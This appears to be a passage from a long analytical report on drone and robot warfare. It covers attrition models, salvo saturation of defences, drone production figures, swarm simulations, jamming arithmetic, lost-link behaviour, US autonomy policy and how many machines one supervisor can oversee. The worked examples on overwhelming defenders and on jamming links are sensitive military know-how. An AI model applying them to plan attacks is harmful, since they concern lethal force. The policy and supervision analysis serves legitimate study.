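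Staying within range of an underwater vehicle is the larger problem. A supervisor needs a ship, buoy or other relay within a few kilometres of the vehicle, and a relay that follows it for days makes a secret mission much easier to detect. A fibre-optic cable can carry video, but it limits how far the vehicle can travel and can snag. The vehicle can also surface to use radio, which exposes it. If it surfaces every six hours while travelling at 3 knots, it covers 33 kilometres between contacts.

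An underwater vehicle on a long mission can therefore either attack only targets that people chose before it left, or choose and attack its own targets between contacts with its supervisor. It would be misleading to call the second arrangement supervised if the supervisor could change the mission only four times a day.

In the best-known underwater attack, people could choose the target in advance. In December 2025 the SBU claimed that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drone had critically damaged a Russian submarine moored at Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Janes reports that the submarine closest to the explosion stayed in place afterwards and sat visibly low at the stern, while two others had moved. This supports the Ukrainian claim but doesn't show how badly the submarine was damaged. There seems to be no documented fight between two uncrewed underwater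 vehicles.

### New naval formations in 2026

The United States is bringing aerial, surface and underwater attack drones into the same units. On 13 August 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced Task Force Falcon Strike. Military staff will operate one-way attack drones above, on and below the sea, according to CENTCOM's press release, published by Seapower as *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). Gulf News' *US military launches first-ever multinational attack drone task force* reports that American special operations staff will lead the unit and that CENTCOM has invited countries in the region to join. Голос Америки, the Ukrainian service of Voice of America, reported that Bahrain had joined by 30 September.

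Falcon Strike builds on an American unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, which launched an attack drone from a warship in December 2025. Gulf News reports that in July 2026 it used uncrewed attack vessels against Iranian port facilities. These combat operations targeted ports rather than enemy machines, and CENTCOM has not claimed that the vessels chose their own targets.

In Digital Talon, a 2023 American exercise, an uncrewed boat scored direct hits on a target boat every time it fired, while an operator ashore made the engagement decisions, according to a Navy release published by EIN Presswire as *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea*.

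The Pentagon now wants to expand autonomy across all its services. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. According to Voice of America's Russian service, Americans use "autonomous warfare" to mean AI-based weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human control. Such weapons would go well beyond what Scorpion Strike or the boats in the Black Sea are known to have done. So far, the command has only been announced.

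## How numbers, cost and replacement decide the outcome

The reported fights between USVs in the Black Sea were duels. In a larger battle, the result depends much more on how many machines each side has, how many it loses in each attack and how quickly it can replace them. Two models of attrition, the gradual loss of a force in combat, help explain this, although their inventors were thinking of soldiers and crewed warships.

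### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a fight in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. Each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the numbers of machines left on the two sides, a is the rate at which one A machine destroys enemies, and b is the corresponding rate for one B machine. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, but only in direct proportion to each machine's effectiveness.

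If 100 machines fight 80 equally good ones to the end, 60 of the larger force survive (√(100² − 80²) = 60). The larger force loses fewer machines because it has more of them shooting and each comes under less fire. A side with half as many machines as its enemy needs machines four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

Fighting a divided enemy one part at a time is also an advantage. If a force of 100 machines fights 80 enemies and then another 60, the second fight should be a draw, because 60 of the original 100 survive the first. If all 140 enemies arrived together, they would win with about 98 left.

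Lanchester's square law suits armed boats or ground robots that can keep shooting, but not interceptor drones that destroy themselves along with their targets. If 100 interceptors that never miss meet 80 attack drones, 20 interceptors remain, not the 60 the law would predict. The strength of interceptors grows only in proportion to their numbers, so a force half the size needs twice the hit rate to match a larger one, which is impossible if the larger force's hit rate is above 50%.

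Other assumptions in Lanchester's equations also fail. The equations describe two isolated forces without reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out, but both armies in Ukraine constantly receive new drones. The equations also assume that machines never waste shots on a target that another machine is already destroying. Even crewed air combat, including the Battle of Britain and the Korean War, has not followed the square law.

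### The salvo model

Missiles and explosive drones often arrive in groups, and the defender can stop some of them. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives a model for this kind of fighting:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔB is the number of units that side B loses in one salvo. A and B are the numbers of units on each side, α is the number of accurate shots each A unit fires, b₃ is the number of those shots each B unit can stop, and b₁ is the number of hits needed to put one B unit out of action. An explosive drone counts as a single shot, so its α is the rate at which it hits if it isn't stopped.

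Suppose ten defending robots can stop two attacks each, and one hit destroys a robot. If 30 drones with an 80% hit rate attack, 24 of them are on course to hit. The defenders stop 20 and lose four robots. If 40 drones attack, 32 are on course to hit and 12 get through, which is enough to destroy all ten robots.

| Attackers | On course to hit | Stopped | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
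| 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 35 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| 40 | 32 | 20 | 10 |

The defenders can stop every drone that would hit if there are 25 attackers or fewer. Beyond that they have no capacity left, so each additional accurate drone destroys a robot. With 38 attackers, about 50% more, the defenders lose all their robots.

An attacker can therefore gain a lot by saving up drones for one large attack. Two waves of 20 would destroy nothing if the defenders could reload in between, while 40 drones at once would destroy everything. The defenders' losses also make the next attack easier. The six robots that survive an attack by 30 drones can stop only 12 more, so a second wave of 30 would destroy them all.

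These figures understate the defenders' losses because they assume that the robots shoot only at drones that would otherwise hit. If the robots stop 20 of 30 drones at random, ten get through and eight hit, so the defenders lose eight robots instead of four. The model also uses averages. With 25 attackers, an average of 20 drones would be on course to hit, but if hits are independent, the number would exceed 20 in about 42% of attacks.

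Hughes found that numbers are the most consistently useful attribute of a force. If a side has half as many ships as its enemy, each of its ships needs twice the striking power, defences and staying power (the number of hits a ship can take) to match it. Doubling both striking power and staying power corresponds to the fourfold effectiveness that Lanchester's law requires of units in a force half the size of its enemy.

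He also found that the stronger side is less certain to win as striking power grows relative to the ability to survive. Small drones are an extreme case, since a single drone can destroy an expensive machine but rarely survives a hit. Surprise or a badly timed defence could therefore matter more in a drone battle than in a fight between armoured ships.

Neither model can predict a battle well. Hughes cites a 1990 study by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations reproduced past sea battles when given the actual hit rates and firing times. Nobody knows those values before a battle, and a more detailed model would need even more such values.

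### What each kill costs

A defender can stop nearly every drone and still run out of money or ammunition. The cost of a kill is the price of an interceptor multiplied by the number used per kill, which the defender can compare with the price of the target.

Defenders often have to use disproportionately expensive weapons against cheap drones, as *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) notes. Ukrainian crews spent $270,000 to $360,000 firing dozens of shells at a single drone without hitting it.

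*Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that interceptor drones cost hundreds of times less than missile systems and dozens of times less than Shaheds. He gave no prices. If "dozens" means 24 and an interceptor hits 40% of the time, destroying a Shahed takes 2.5 interceptors on average, which together cost about a tenth as much as the Shahed.

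That is a very good exchange for Ukraine, but the comparison with Shaheds makes the interceptors look more cost-effective than they are. Fedorov claimed that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026. Russia launched only a fifth as many Shaheds in October, so most of the drones shot down in March were probably smaller and cheaper.

Decoys also make the exchange worse for the defender. If a decoy costs a tenth as much as a Shahed, the 2.5 interceptors needed to destroy it cost slightly more than the decoy. The defender may still be right to fire, because a drone that reaches a power station can do damage worth far more than the drone or an interceptor. But if the defender has to spend more than the attacker month after month, it may eventually run out of supplies.

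### How many drones each country makes

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output differ by a factor of two. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's claim. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) cites a lower estimate from unnamed analysts and gives figures for Russia and China. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, gives a figure for FPV drones alone in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026) and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) give daily figures for individual types.

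| Country and type | Output | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 10 million a year, target 20 million | President Zelenskyy, July 2026 |
| Ukraine, aerial and naval drones | 5–6 million in 2026 | Unnamed analysts |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | 8–9 million planned for 2026 | Firsov |
| Ukraine, interceptors | Over 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026 | Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister |
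| Ukraine, long-range drones | About 300 a day, 1,000 planned | Militarnyi, August 2026 |
| Russia, all drones | 1.2–1.8 million a year | Ukrainian intelligence |
| China, all drones | About 2 million a year, mostly simple civilian models | TechRadar, citing general estimates |

The analysts' total for Ukraine is smaller than Firsov's figure for FPV drones alone, so at least one figure is wrong or the two cover different things. Counting planned output or factory capacity may explain some of the gap. Ukraine also has a reason to give high figures, since it is asking its allies to pay for expanding production. According to TechRadar, a deputy defence minister told NATO parliamentarians that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year with enough allied money.

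UA.News reports that the Pentagon ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company under Drone Dominance, a programme to buy modern, affordable drones for the US military. At the rate Zelenskyy claims, Ukraine makes that many drones in just over an hour. The order is little evidence of how many drones American factories could build in a war.

Growth figures need similar care. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) bases its headline on deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency, which the ministry says increased "by almost 3.7 times". If that means almost 3.7 times as many drones as a year earlier, the increase is almost 270%, not 370%. The agency also signed contracts for 5.5 times as many drones, but some of those may not have been delivered yet.

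If the estimates are roughly right, Ukraine makes about three to eight times as many drones as Russia. Under the square law, that lead would be overwhelming if all these drones fought each other. But most of Ukraine's drones are small FPV models that can't catch a Shahed or reach a distant factory, so having more of them does little to make up for a shortage of fast interceptors. At the daily rates in the table, interceptors would be about 5% of Zelenskyy's total and long-range drones about 1%.

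### Replacement, repair and updates

Deliveries and losses determine how large a fleet an army can maintain. If an army receives 100 machines a day and loses 5% of its fleet a day, the fleet settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. Doubling deliveries or halving the loss rate would double the fleet. If crews could quickly repair a third of the lost machines, the fleet would grow to 3,000.

Repair helps most with boats, ground robots and reusable aircraft. Explosive drones that hit their targets can't be repaired, so over time crews can't use more of them than factories deliver. Deliveries also help an army recover from a defeat, as Axe argued about the failed 28-robot assault.

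Batteries limit how many of the available machines can fight at once. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and its battery takes an hour to recharge. Keeping ten such drones in the air continuously takes 40 batteries, plus chargers and people to swap them. A defender who launches interceptors only after detecting a target needs far fewer batteries, but has less time to reach the target.

Software is the easiest part of a machine to replace. Once a team has fixed a guidance fault, units may be able to install the new version on thousands of drones without waiting for a factory, though an error in the update can affect all of them. Physical limits, such as an interceptor's top speed, take longer to overcome.

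Ukraine adapts its hardware quickly. Its defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, according to UA.News. The new models help Ukraine respond to new Russian drones, but having so many must also make training, repairs and software updates harder.

### Swarms against swarms in simulation

Recent simulations compare the value of having more machines with the value of having better weapons. The simulated machines are fully autonomous and have no supervisor, and none of these studies checked its results against real swarm battles.

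*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) describes battles in which 50 to 100 armed attackers headed for a valuable target and 30 to 400 armed defenders flew out to meet them. Each machine shot at the nearest enemy and could keep shooting. The outcome changed sharply around a critical number of defenders. Below that number most attackers survived, and well above it almost none did.

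The critical number of defenders rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers. Rate of fire mattered less than numbers, and half as many defenders had to fire about 3.2 times as fast to compensate. The simulation came fairly close to Lanchester's law, which would require four times the rate, as one might expect with machines that survive their own attacks.

Their formula can also help a buyer choose between machines. Against 50 attackers with a weapon range of 6 units, a defender needs about 99 machines with a range of 4 and twice the attackers' rate of fire, or about 83 with a range of 6 and the same rate of fire. The longer-range machine is the better buy if it costs less than 1.2 times as much as the shorter-range one.

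Weapon range also made a large difference in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026), which calculated how many defenders it would take to protect a target from 50 attackers. When the attackers' weapons reached 10% further, it took 52 or 65 defenders, depending on how the model handled losses. When the defenders' weapons reached 10% further, it took 37 or 30.

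A simpler model gave 21 as the number of defenders needed in both cases. In that model, defenders kept driving attackers away after the attackers had almost certainly destroyed them, an error Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". A planner who relied on the simpler model against the longer-range attackers would have sent less than half the defenders needed.

### Does the side with better code win?

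*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) provides the most direct test of the Hoover Institution essay's claim that the better code wins. It compares three sets of tactics for the same simulated interceptors. In each run, 10 to 16 interceptors defended several sites against 8 to 12 intruders that made evasive turns. Each interceptor was lost along with the intruder it destroyed.

When every interceptor chased the nearest intruder, the defence stopped about 80% of intruders on average, but stopped all of them in only 14.6% of runs. Several interceptors could chase the same intruder while another went free. Software that tried to assign at least one interceptor to every intruder stopped all the intruders in 94.6% of runs. More advanced software, which planned for an enemy trying to evade the interceptors, raised this to 96.8%.

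This is strong evidence that software can decide a battle between otherwise equal forces. But nearly all the gain came from a fairly simple improvement, so a side with good software may not gain much from making it excellent. Clark and colleagues also found a large effect from a simple rule, which told attackers to fly around the defenders. In one simulated fight between two swarms of 40 machines with identical weapons and flight performance, the attackers won because the defenders had no such rule and ended up chasing them.

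Allen's test favoured the defenders in other ways. They were faster than the intruders, always had both sides' positions and had perfect communications. The intruders turned on a fixed schedule and never reacted to an approaching interceptor. In war, an enemy would study the defenders' tactics and change its own, so an advantage from better software might not last long.

The defenders also never had fewer machines than the attackers. If each interceptor can destroy only one drone, ten interceptors can't stop eleven drones, however good their software is. Raising the hit rate from 60% to 90% destroys as many drones as adding 50% more interceptors, but no software can raise it above 100%. A factory can keep building more machines as long as it has money, parts and workers.

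The air war over Ukraine also counts against the Hoover essay's prediction that the side with better code will win, since better homing software only partly made up for the speed of Russia's jet-powered drones. Code probably matters most when the two sides have similar numbers and hardware. The essay's advice to build very large numbers of cheap machines has better support than this prediction.

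## Radio links and what machines do without them

Allen's simulated interceptors had perfect communications, but real machines depend on radio links that hills can block and enemies can jam. Each machine sends video, its position, and reports on its battery, weapons and faults. Its supervisors send steering commands, new orders, approvals to attack and the command to stop.

Video needs far more capacity than anything else on the link. Usable video takes around 2 megabits per second, while a 100-byte position report every second takes 800 bits per second, or 2,500 times less. A stop command can be even shorter. Remote control needs continuous video, but the supervisor of an autonomous machine could manage for a while with position reports and an occasional picture.

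### The main kinds of link

| Link | Reach | Delay there and back | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Line of sight | Under a millisecond, plus processing | Video | Jamming, hills and buildings |
| Relay drone | Beyond the hill or horizon | Slightly longer | Video | Losing the relay cuts off every machine that uses it |
| High-orbit satellite | About a third of the globe | About half a second | Video, with a suitable antenna | Delay |
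| Low-orbit satellites | Almost anywhere with open sky | Usually under a tenth of a second | Video | Dependence on whoever runs the satellites |
| Optical fibre | Length of the cable, often 10–20 km | Under a millisecond, plus processing | Very high | The cable snags or breaks |
| Network among machines | Grows with the number of machines | Grows with each relay | Shrinks with each relay | Many transmitters to detect and jam |

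Operators can reach aircraft by direct radio at much greater distances than ground robots. On flat land, a 10-metre mast has a line of sight of about 47 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres, but only about 15 kilometres to a robot with its antenna 1 metre above the ground. Trees and buildings shorten both distances. A relay drone overhead solves much of this problem, although its battery limits how long it can stay there.

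A drone controlled through optical fibre unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Radio jamming can't affect the signal, and the link gives off no radio waves for an enemy to detect. But a soldier can cut the cable with scissors, and a swarm of 50 such drones would leave 50 cables across the same fields.

Machines can also relay messages to the supervisor through one another. If each of five relays works 95% of the time, the whole chain works 77% of the time. With a second, independent chain, at least one would work 95% of the time. But one jammer can disrupt both chains if they pass close to it, so the real gain is probably smaller.

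Satellites have made remote control of ground robots in Ukraine much more dependable. Noone reports that Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites, keeps Ukrainian operators connected for far longer than conventional radio, which is easy to jam. Robert Tollast, the RUSI analyst, calls Starlink "not impervious" to jamming but says its ability to switch rapidly between high frequencies helps it resist.

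Starlink also shows the danger of depending on someone else's satellites. In February 2026, it blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage unrelated to either side's robots. According to Noone, Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink, because Ukrainian drones have repeatedly destroyed Russia's expensive, truck-sized jammers.

### What half a second costs

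A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up. A drone's picture has to travel up to it and down to the pilot, and the pilot's reply has to make the same trip back, a total of some 143,000 kilometres. At the speed of light this takes nearly half a second. Even if the pilot reacts instantly, a drone flying at 139 metres per second moves about 70 metres between sending a picture and receiving a correction based on it. Over a low-orbit link with a round trip of 0.05 seconds, it would move only 7 metres.

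The delay also shortens the time a supervisor has to decide. An interceptor closing head-on with a jet-powered drone covers the last 500 metres in 2.3 seconds. The half-second delay through a high-orbit satellite leaves the supervisor 1.8 seconds of that to notice a mistake and send the stop command. The delay hardly matters for a ground robot at 20 kilometres per hour, which moves less than 3 metres in half a second.

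### Why a small jammer can win

A jammer drowns out a radio signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. In free space, with no obstacles or reflections, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If all the antennas are equal, the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and the sender, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the receiver. Suppose an operator transmits at 1 watt from 10 kilometres away and a 10-watt jammer is 2 kilometres from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is five times closer, so its signal is 10 × 5², or 250 times, stronger at the drone. That is about 24 decibels. The jammer's higher power accounts for 10 of those decibels and its shorter distance for the other 14.

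Because distance matters so much, a 1-watt relay drone 1 kilometre from the receiving drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 250 times to 2.5 times. However, the relay would have to fly closer to the enemy, where it is easier to shoot down.

Ground robots are usually worse off. Reflections make radio signals weaken faster near the ground, and in simple models their strength falls with the fourth power of distance. At the robot, the same jammer's signal would then be 6,250 times stronger (about 38 decibels) than the operator's, unless a hill shielded the robot from the jammer.

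An operator can also resist jamming by spreading a signal over a much wider band than it needs, using a code that the receiver knows. Spreading a command channel of 1 kilobit per second over a 10-megahertz band strengthens it by about 10,000 to 1 relative to the jamming. After allowing for the jammer's 250-to-1 advantage, the command is still 40 times stronger than the jamming. If the drone flies within 500 metres of the jammer, that margin shrinks to 2.5, which is probably too little for a dependable link.

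Video benefits much less from spreading, because a 2-megabit signal already fills much of the band and gains only about 5 to 1. Video also travels from the drone to the operator, so the jammer has to drown it out at the operator's antenna. If the jammer is 12 kilometres from the operator and the drone transmits at 1 watt from 10 kilometres, the jamming is about seven times stronger than the video, and the picture fails even after spreading. A supervisor could therefore still be able to stop the machine but have no video to help them decide whether to do so.

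### Four kinds of lost-link behaviour

Designers or operators choose in advance what a machine will do if it loses contact. This lost-link behaviour determines how much control people keep and how much an enemy can gain by jamming.

The most cautious choice is to return. Returning prevents further attacks and may save the machine, but an enemy can then send a whole force home with a few jammers. It also requires navigation that works under jamming, and a drone flying back unannounced may look hostile to its own side. Some machines cannot return. In July 2026 Ukraine dropped a robot with a machine gun onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-occupied land south of Mykolaiv, as Noone reports. Water separates the spit from Ukrainian-held territory, so a robot on wheels or tracks could not drive home.

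A robot that loses its radio link can wait and continue if the link comes back. A ground robot can park under trees for hours on little power, though enemy drones may spot it. An aircraft with a 20-minute battery can circle for only a few minutes, and an interceptor can't wait at all because its target will be gone.

A machine can instead continue to a target that a person has already approved. This keeps most of the military effect, and a person still chose the target. However, the approval may become outdated, and nobody can withdraw it. People may climb into an enemy vehicle during the ten minutes a robot takes to reach it. The risk is much smaller for a drone ten seconds from its target.

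The last possibility is for the machine to keep selecting targets. It loses little fighting power when the link fails, but it moves from supervised to full autonomy. Suppose 20 machines each attack once every ten minutes and choose the wrong target 2% of the time. In half an hour without contact, they would make 60 attacks, about one of them on the wrong target. If a software fault made them mistake friendly drones for enemy ones, far more of the attacks could be wrong, and no one could intervene after the first mistake.

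### What American policy requires

The United States used to have an explicit rule about lost links. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

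The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing, so without a link it has to stop. But if the attack still fits the intended time and area, the directive does not require the weapon to stop merely because the link has failed.

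The 2023 text still addresses this problem through its approval procedure, so the change is smaller than it looks. Semi-autonomous weapons can skip a review by senior officials only if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. A drone that starts choosing its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

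The directive exempts autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment and an operator supervises them. It defines such supervision as the ability to end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. Supervision would probably not meet that definition if jamming removed the operator's only means of stopping the weapon.

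These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the memorandum also reversed several earlier oversight requirements. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement.

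A policy change could affect existing weapons quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Changing what those weapons do when they lose their radio link might require new orders or a software setting rather than new hardware.

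### How jamming drives autonomy

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to have drones do more of the work with onboard software. Suppose 100 remotely controlled drones attack and half of them lose their link just before impact. If those all miss and the others hit 60% of the time, the attack scores 30 hits. Homing software that let the cut-off drones hit 40% of the time would add 20 more. The army could then pay up to two-thirds more for each drone and still get as many hits per dollar.

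The war in Ukraine provides evidence of this pressure. Ukraine's security service said that when some of its drones lost their signal during its June 2025 attack on Russian bombers at their airfields, software flew them along planned routes to designated targets. People had chosen those targets beforehand, so the drones were continuing an approved attack. Russia faces similar pressure from Ukrainian electronic warfare, as in Operation Vivaldi. Noone writes that full autonomy is increasingly common among both sides' aerial drones. That may overstate how much the drones do alone, since homing in on a target that a pilot has picked is much better documented than software choosing targets.

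Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy. Ukraine also responded with optical fibre and Starlink, which keep a person in control, and most of its ground robots remained remotely controlled even as they ran many more missions in 2026. Software still has trouble driving robots across the battlefield, though Tollast predicted to Noone that Ukraine would "probably crack the problem at scale".

Better radio links may be less of an alternative to autonomy in other wars. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It places human judgement mainly before launch, when a person authorises the use of force, and argues that the term "loop" wrongly implies continuous supervision. This describes many existing weapons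 well, including homing missiles, but it is less reassuring for a machine that may choose dozens of targets after launch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes software that takes over after a lost connection from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

### When the stop command can't get through

A stop command sent by radio is most likely to fail during an enemy attack, when the enemy has most reason to jam the link. Jamming can also block satellite navigation and the coded replies that identify friendly machines, so the software may make more mistakes at the same time. If the link works for 95% of a battle but four-fifths of the wrong target choices happen during the other 5%, the supervisor could stop at most a fifth of the wrong attacks.

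Designers can reverse the signal, so that the machine attacks only while it keeps receiving permission. If permission has to arrive every ten seconds, the machine stops attacking within ten seconds of losing contact. Jamming then can't make it attack against its supervisor's wishes, but the enemy can stop its attack by jamming. An army that expects heavy jamming may find this unacceptable, especially for machines defending a base.

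### Time and area limits on board

Limits stored on the machine offer a compromise, because they work without a link. A machine might be allowed to attack for ten minutes inside a marked valley and then have to stop. In the earlier example of 20 machines, a ten-minute limit would reduce attacks without contact from 60 to 20. Commanders decide how wide to make these limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) welcomes the directive's new geographic limit, since the 2012 text had only a time limit.

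Both kinds of limit are useful because a time limit alone lets fast machines travel very far. In ten minutes, a ground robot moving at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 3 kilometres, while a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 30 kilometres.

A machine can easily keep accurate time under jamming, but it needs an accurate position to stay within an area limit. Without satellite navigation, even a small heading error takes it further off course with every kilometre. Planners therefore need to leave a margin between the boundary in the software and anything they want to protect. A false satellite signal could cause a much larger error.

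Neither limit helps the machine recognise a wrong target inside the permitted area. If an ambulance enters the valley in the third minute, the software still has to identify it correctly. Designers also have to decide what an armed machine does when its time runs out. A ground robot can switch off its weapon and wait for collection, but an explosive drone has to come down somewhere, and landing it, crashing it or blowing it up can each endanger people below.

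## What a remote supervisor can see, decide and stop

Even with a perfect radio link, a supervisor has time to check only a limited number of targets. Checking one target for one machine may be easy, but with dozens of both, most targets will get no human check unless the attackers are slow.

### The supervisor's work

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided a supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. In a machine battle, the supervisor would decide which machines to send where, then enter their routes, permitted areas and types of target. During the fighting, the supervisor would watch for trouble and step in when necessary. Afterwards, they would compare the recordings with the plan and change whatever had failed.

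Supervisors can control attacks during the fighting in several ways. A machine may have to wait for approval of each target, which makes it only semi-autonomous under the American directive. With a time-limited veto, the machine reports its target and attacks after, say, ten seconds unless the supervisor objects. A supervisor can also watch where a whole group goes and what it attacks in general, and halt or redirect the entire group at once. Vetoes and group monitoring both count as supervised autonomy, but they differ greatly in how closely anyone examines a single target.

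### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively, depends on how long each machine can manage alone. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe the standard way to estimate it:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before it performs too badly. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to deal with one machine. If each machine can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the supervisor can attend to nine others while the first works alone, so the fan-out is ten machines.

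This formula leaves out the time a supervisor may spend waiting for a picture to arrive or working out what a machine has been doing. A later version adds this waiting time to the interaction time. With 8 seconds of waiting per interaction, each machine takes up 18 seconds of the supervisor's time, and the fan-out falls to 90/18 + 1, or six.

Both versions assume that machines need attention one after another. If they need help at random moments, some will need it at the same time. In a standard queueing model with the same average times and no extra waiting for pictures, each of ten machines would wait an average of about 20 seconds for the supervisor. With six machines, the average wait would be about 7 seconds. A parked ground robot can wait 20 seconds, but a defender facing a jet-powered drone may have only 16 seconds to launch an interceptor.

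Earlier research cited by Taranta and colleagues found that one operator could command 8 to 12 robots at once, depending on the circumstances. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues consider it impractical to set one limit for all swarms, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

Group commands can greatly increase the number of robots one person can supervise. If one 10-second command directs 20 robots, the supervisor spends half a second per robot, and the first formula gives a fan-out of 181. But ten seconds is only enough time to tell the robots where to go. Checking 20 separate targets would take much longer.

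### How many targets one person can approve

When many drones attack at once, the number of decisions the supervisor must make matters more than the number of machines. In the earlier example, where a radar detected drones 5 kilometres away, the defender had 67.5 seconds to launch an interceptor against a drone flying at 50 metres per second and 16 seconds against one flying at 139. Suppose 20 drones arrive together and the defender has an interceptor ready for each. Software takes 10 seconds to classify them all, and the supervisor then needs 10 seconds to approve each target.

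Against the slow drones, the supervisor has 57.5 seconds left after classification, which is enough to approve five targets. The other 15 drones get through. Against the fast drones, the supervisor has only 6 seconds left, which is too little time to approve even one target.

Four supervisors could approve all 20 slow drones as targets if they divided them up, but even a hundred supervisors could not approve one fast drone in time. One supervisor could approve all 20 if the radar detected them earlier, at about 12 kilometres for slow drones or about 32 kilometres for fast ones.

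If the supervisor has a veto, the interceptors can launch as soon as the software has classified the drones. Ignoring take-off time, they take about 35 seconds to reach the slow drones and 16 seconds to reach the fast ones. The supervisor can use that time to check targets and call interceptors back.

| Type of control | Slow drones attacked | Slow drones checked by a person | Fast drones attacked | Fast drones checked by a person |
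|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto after launch | 20 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Monitoring the whole group | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The veto lets the defender attack every drone, but a person checks very few of them. If one of the 20 slow "drones" is really a friendly aircraft and the supervisor has time to check only three at random, the chance of checking the friendly aircraft is 15%. Holding back the interceptors until the last possible moment would allow seven checks, but the defender would have no second chance after a miss.

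With group monitoring, nobody checks individual targets. But if the first few interceptors all turn towards friendly drones, the supervisor can call off the rest with one command, unless they have already reached their targets.

### One person and a hundred robots

The main field evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme in which two teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at US Army training sites. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

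The CCAST team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the robots. The commander loaded a plan prepared in advance, started parts of it with single commands, and gave new orders as reports came in. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how an order to inspect a building sent four drones to look at its sides and a fifth to look at its roof. Software could choose the nearest suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route.

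The robots in this test of supervised autonomy carried no live weapons. Printed codes represented enemy fighters, bombs and civilians, and the robots simulated attacks on some of them over Bluetooth. A robot that came too close to a simulated enemy could lose the fight and have to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

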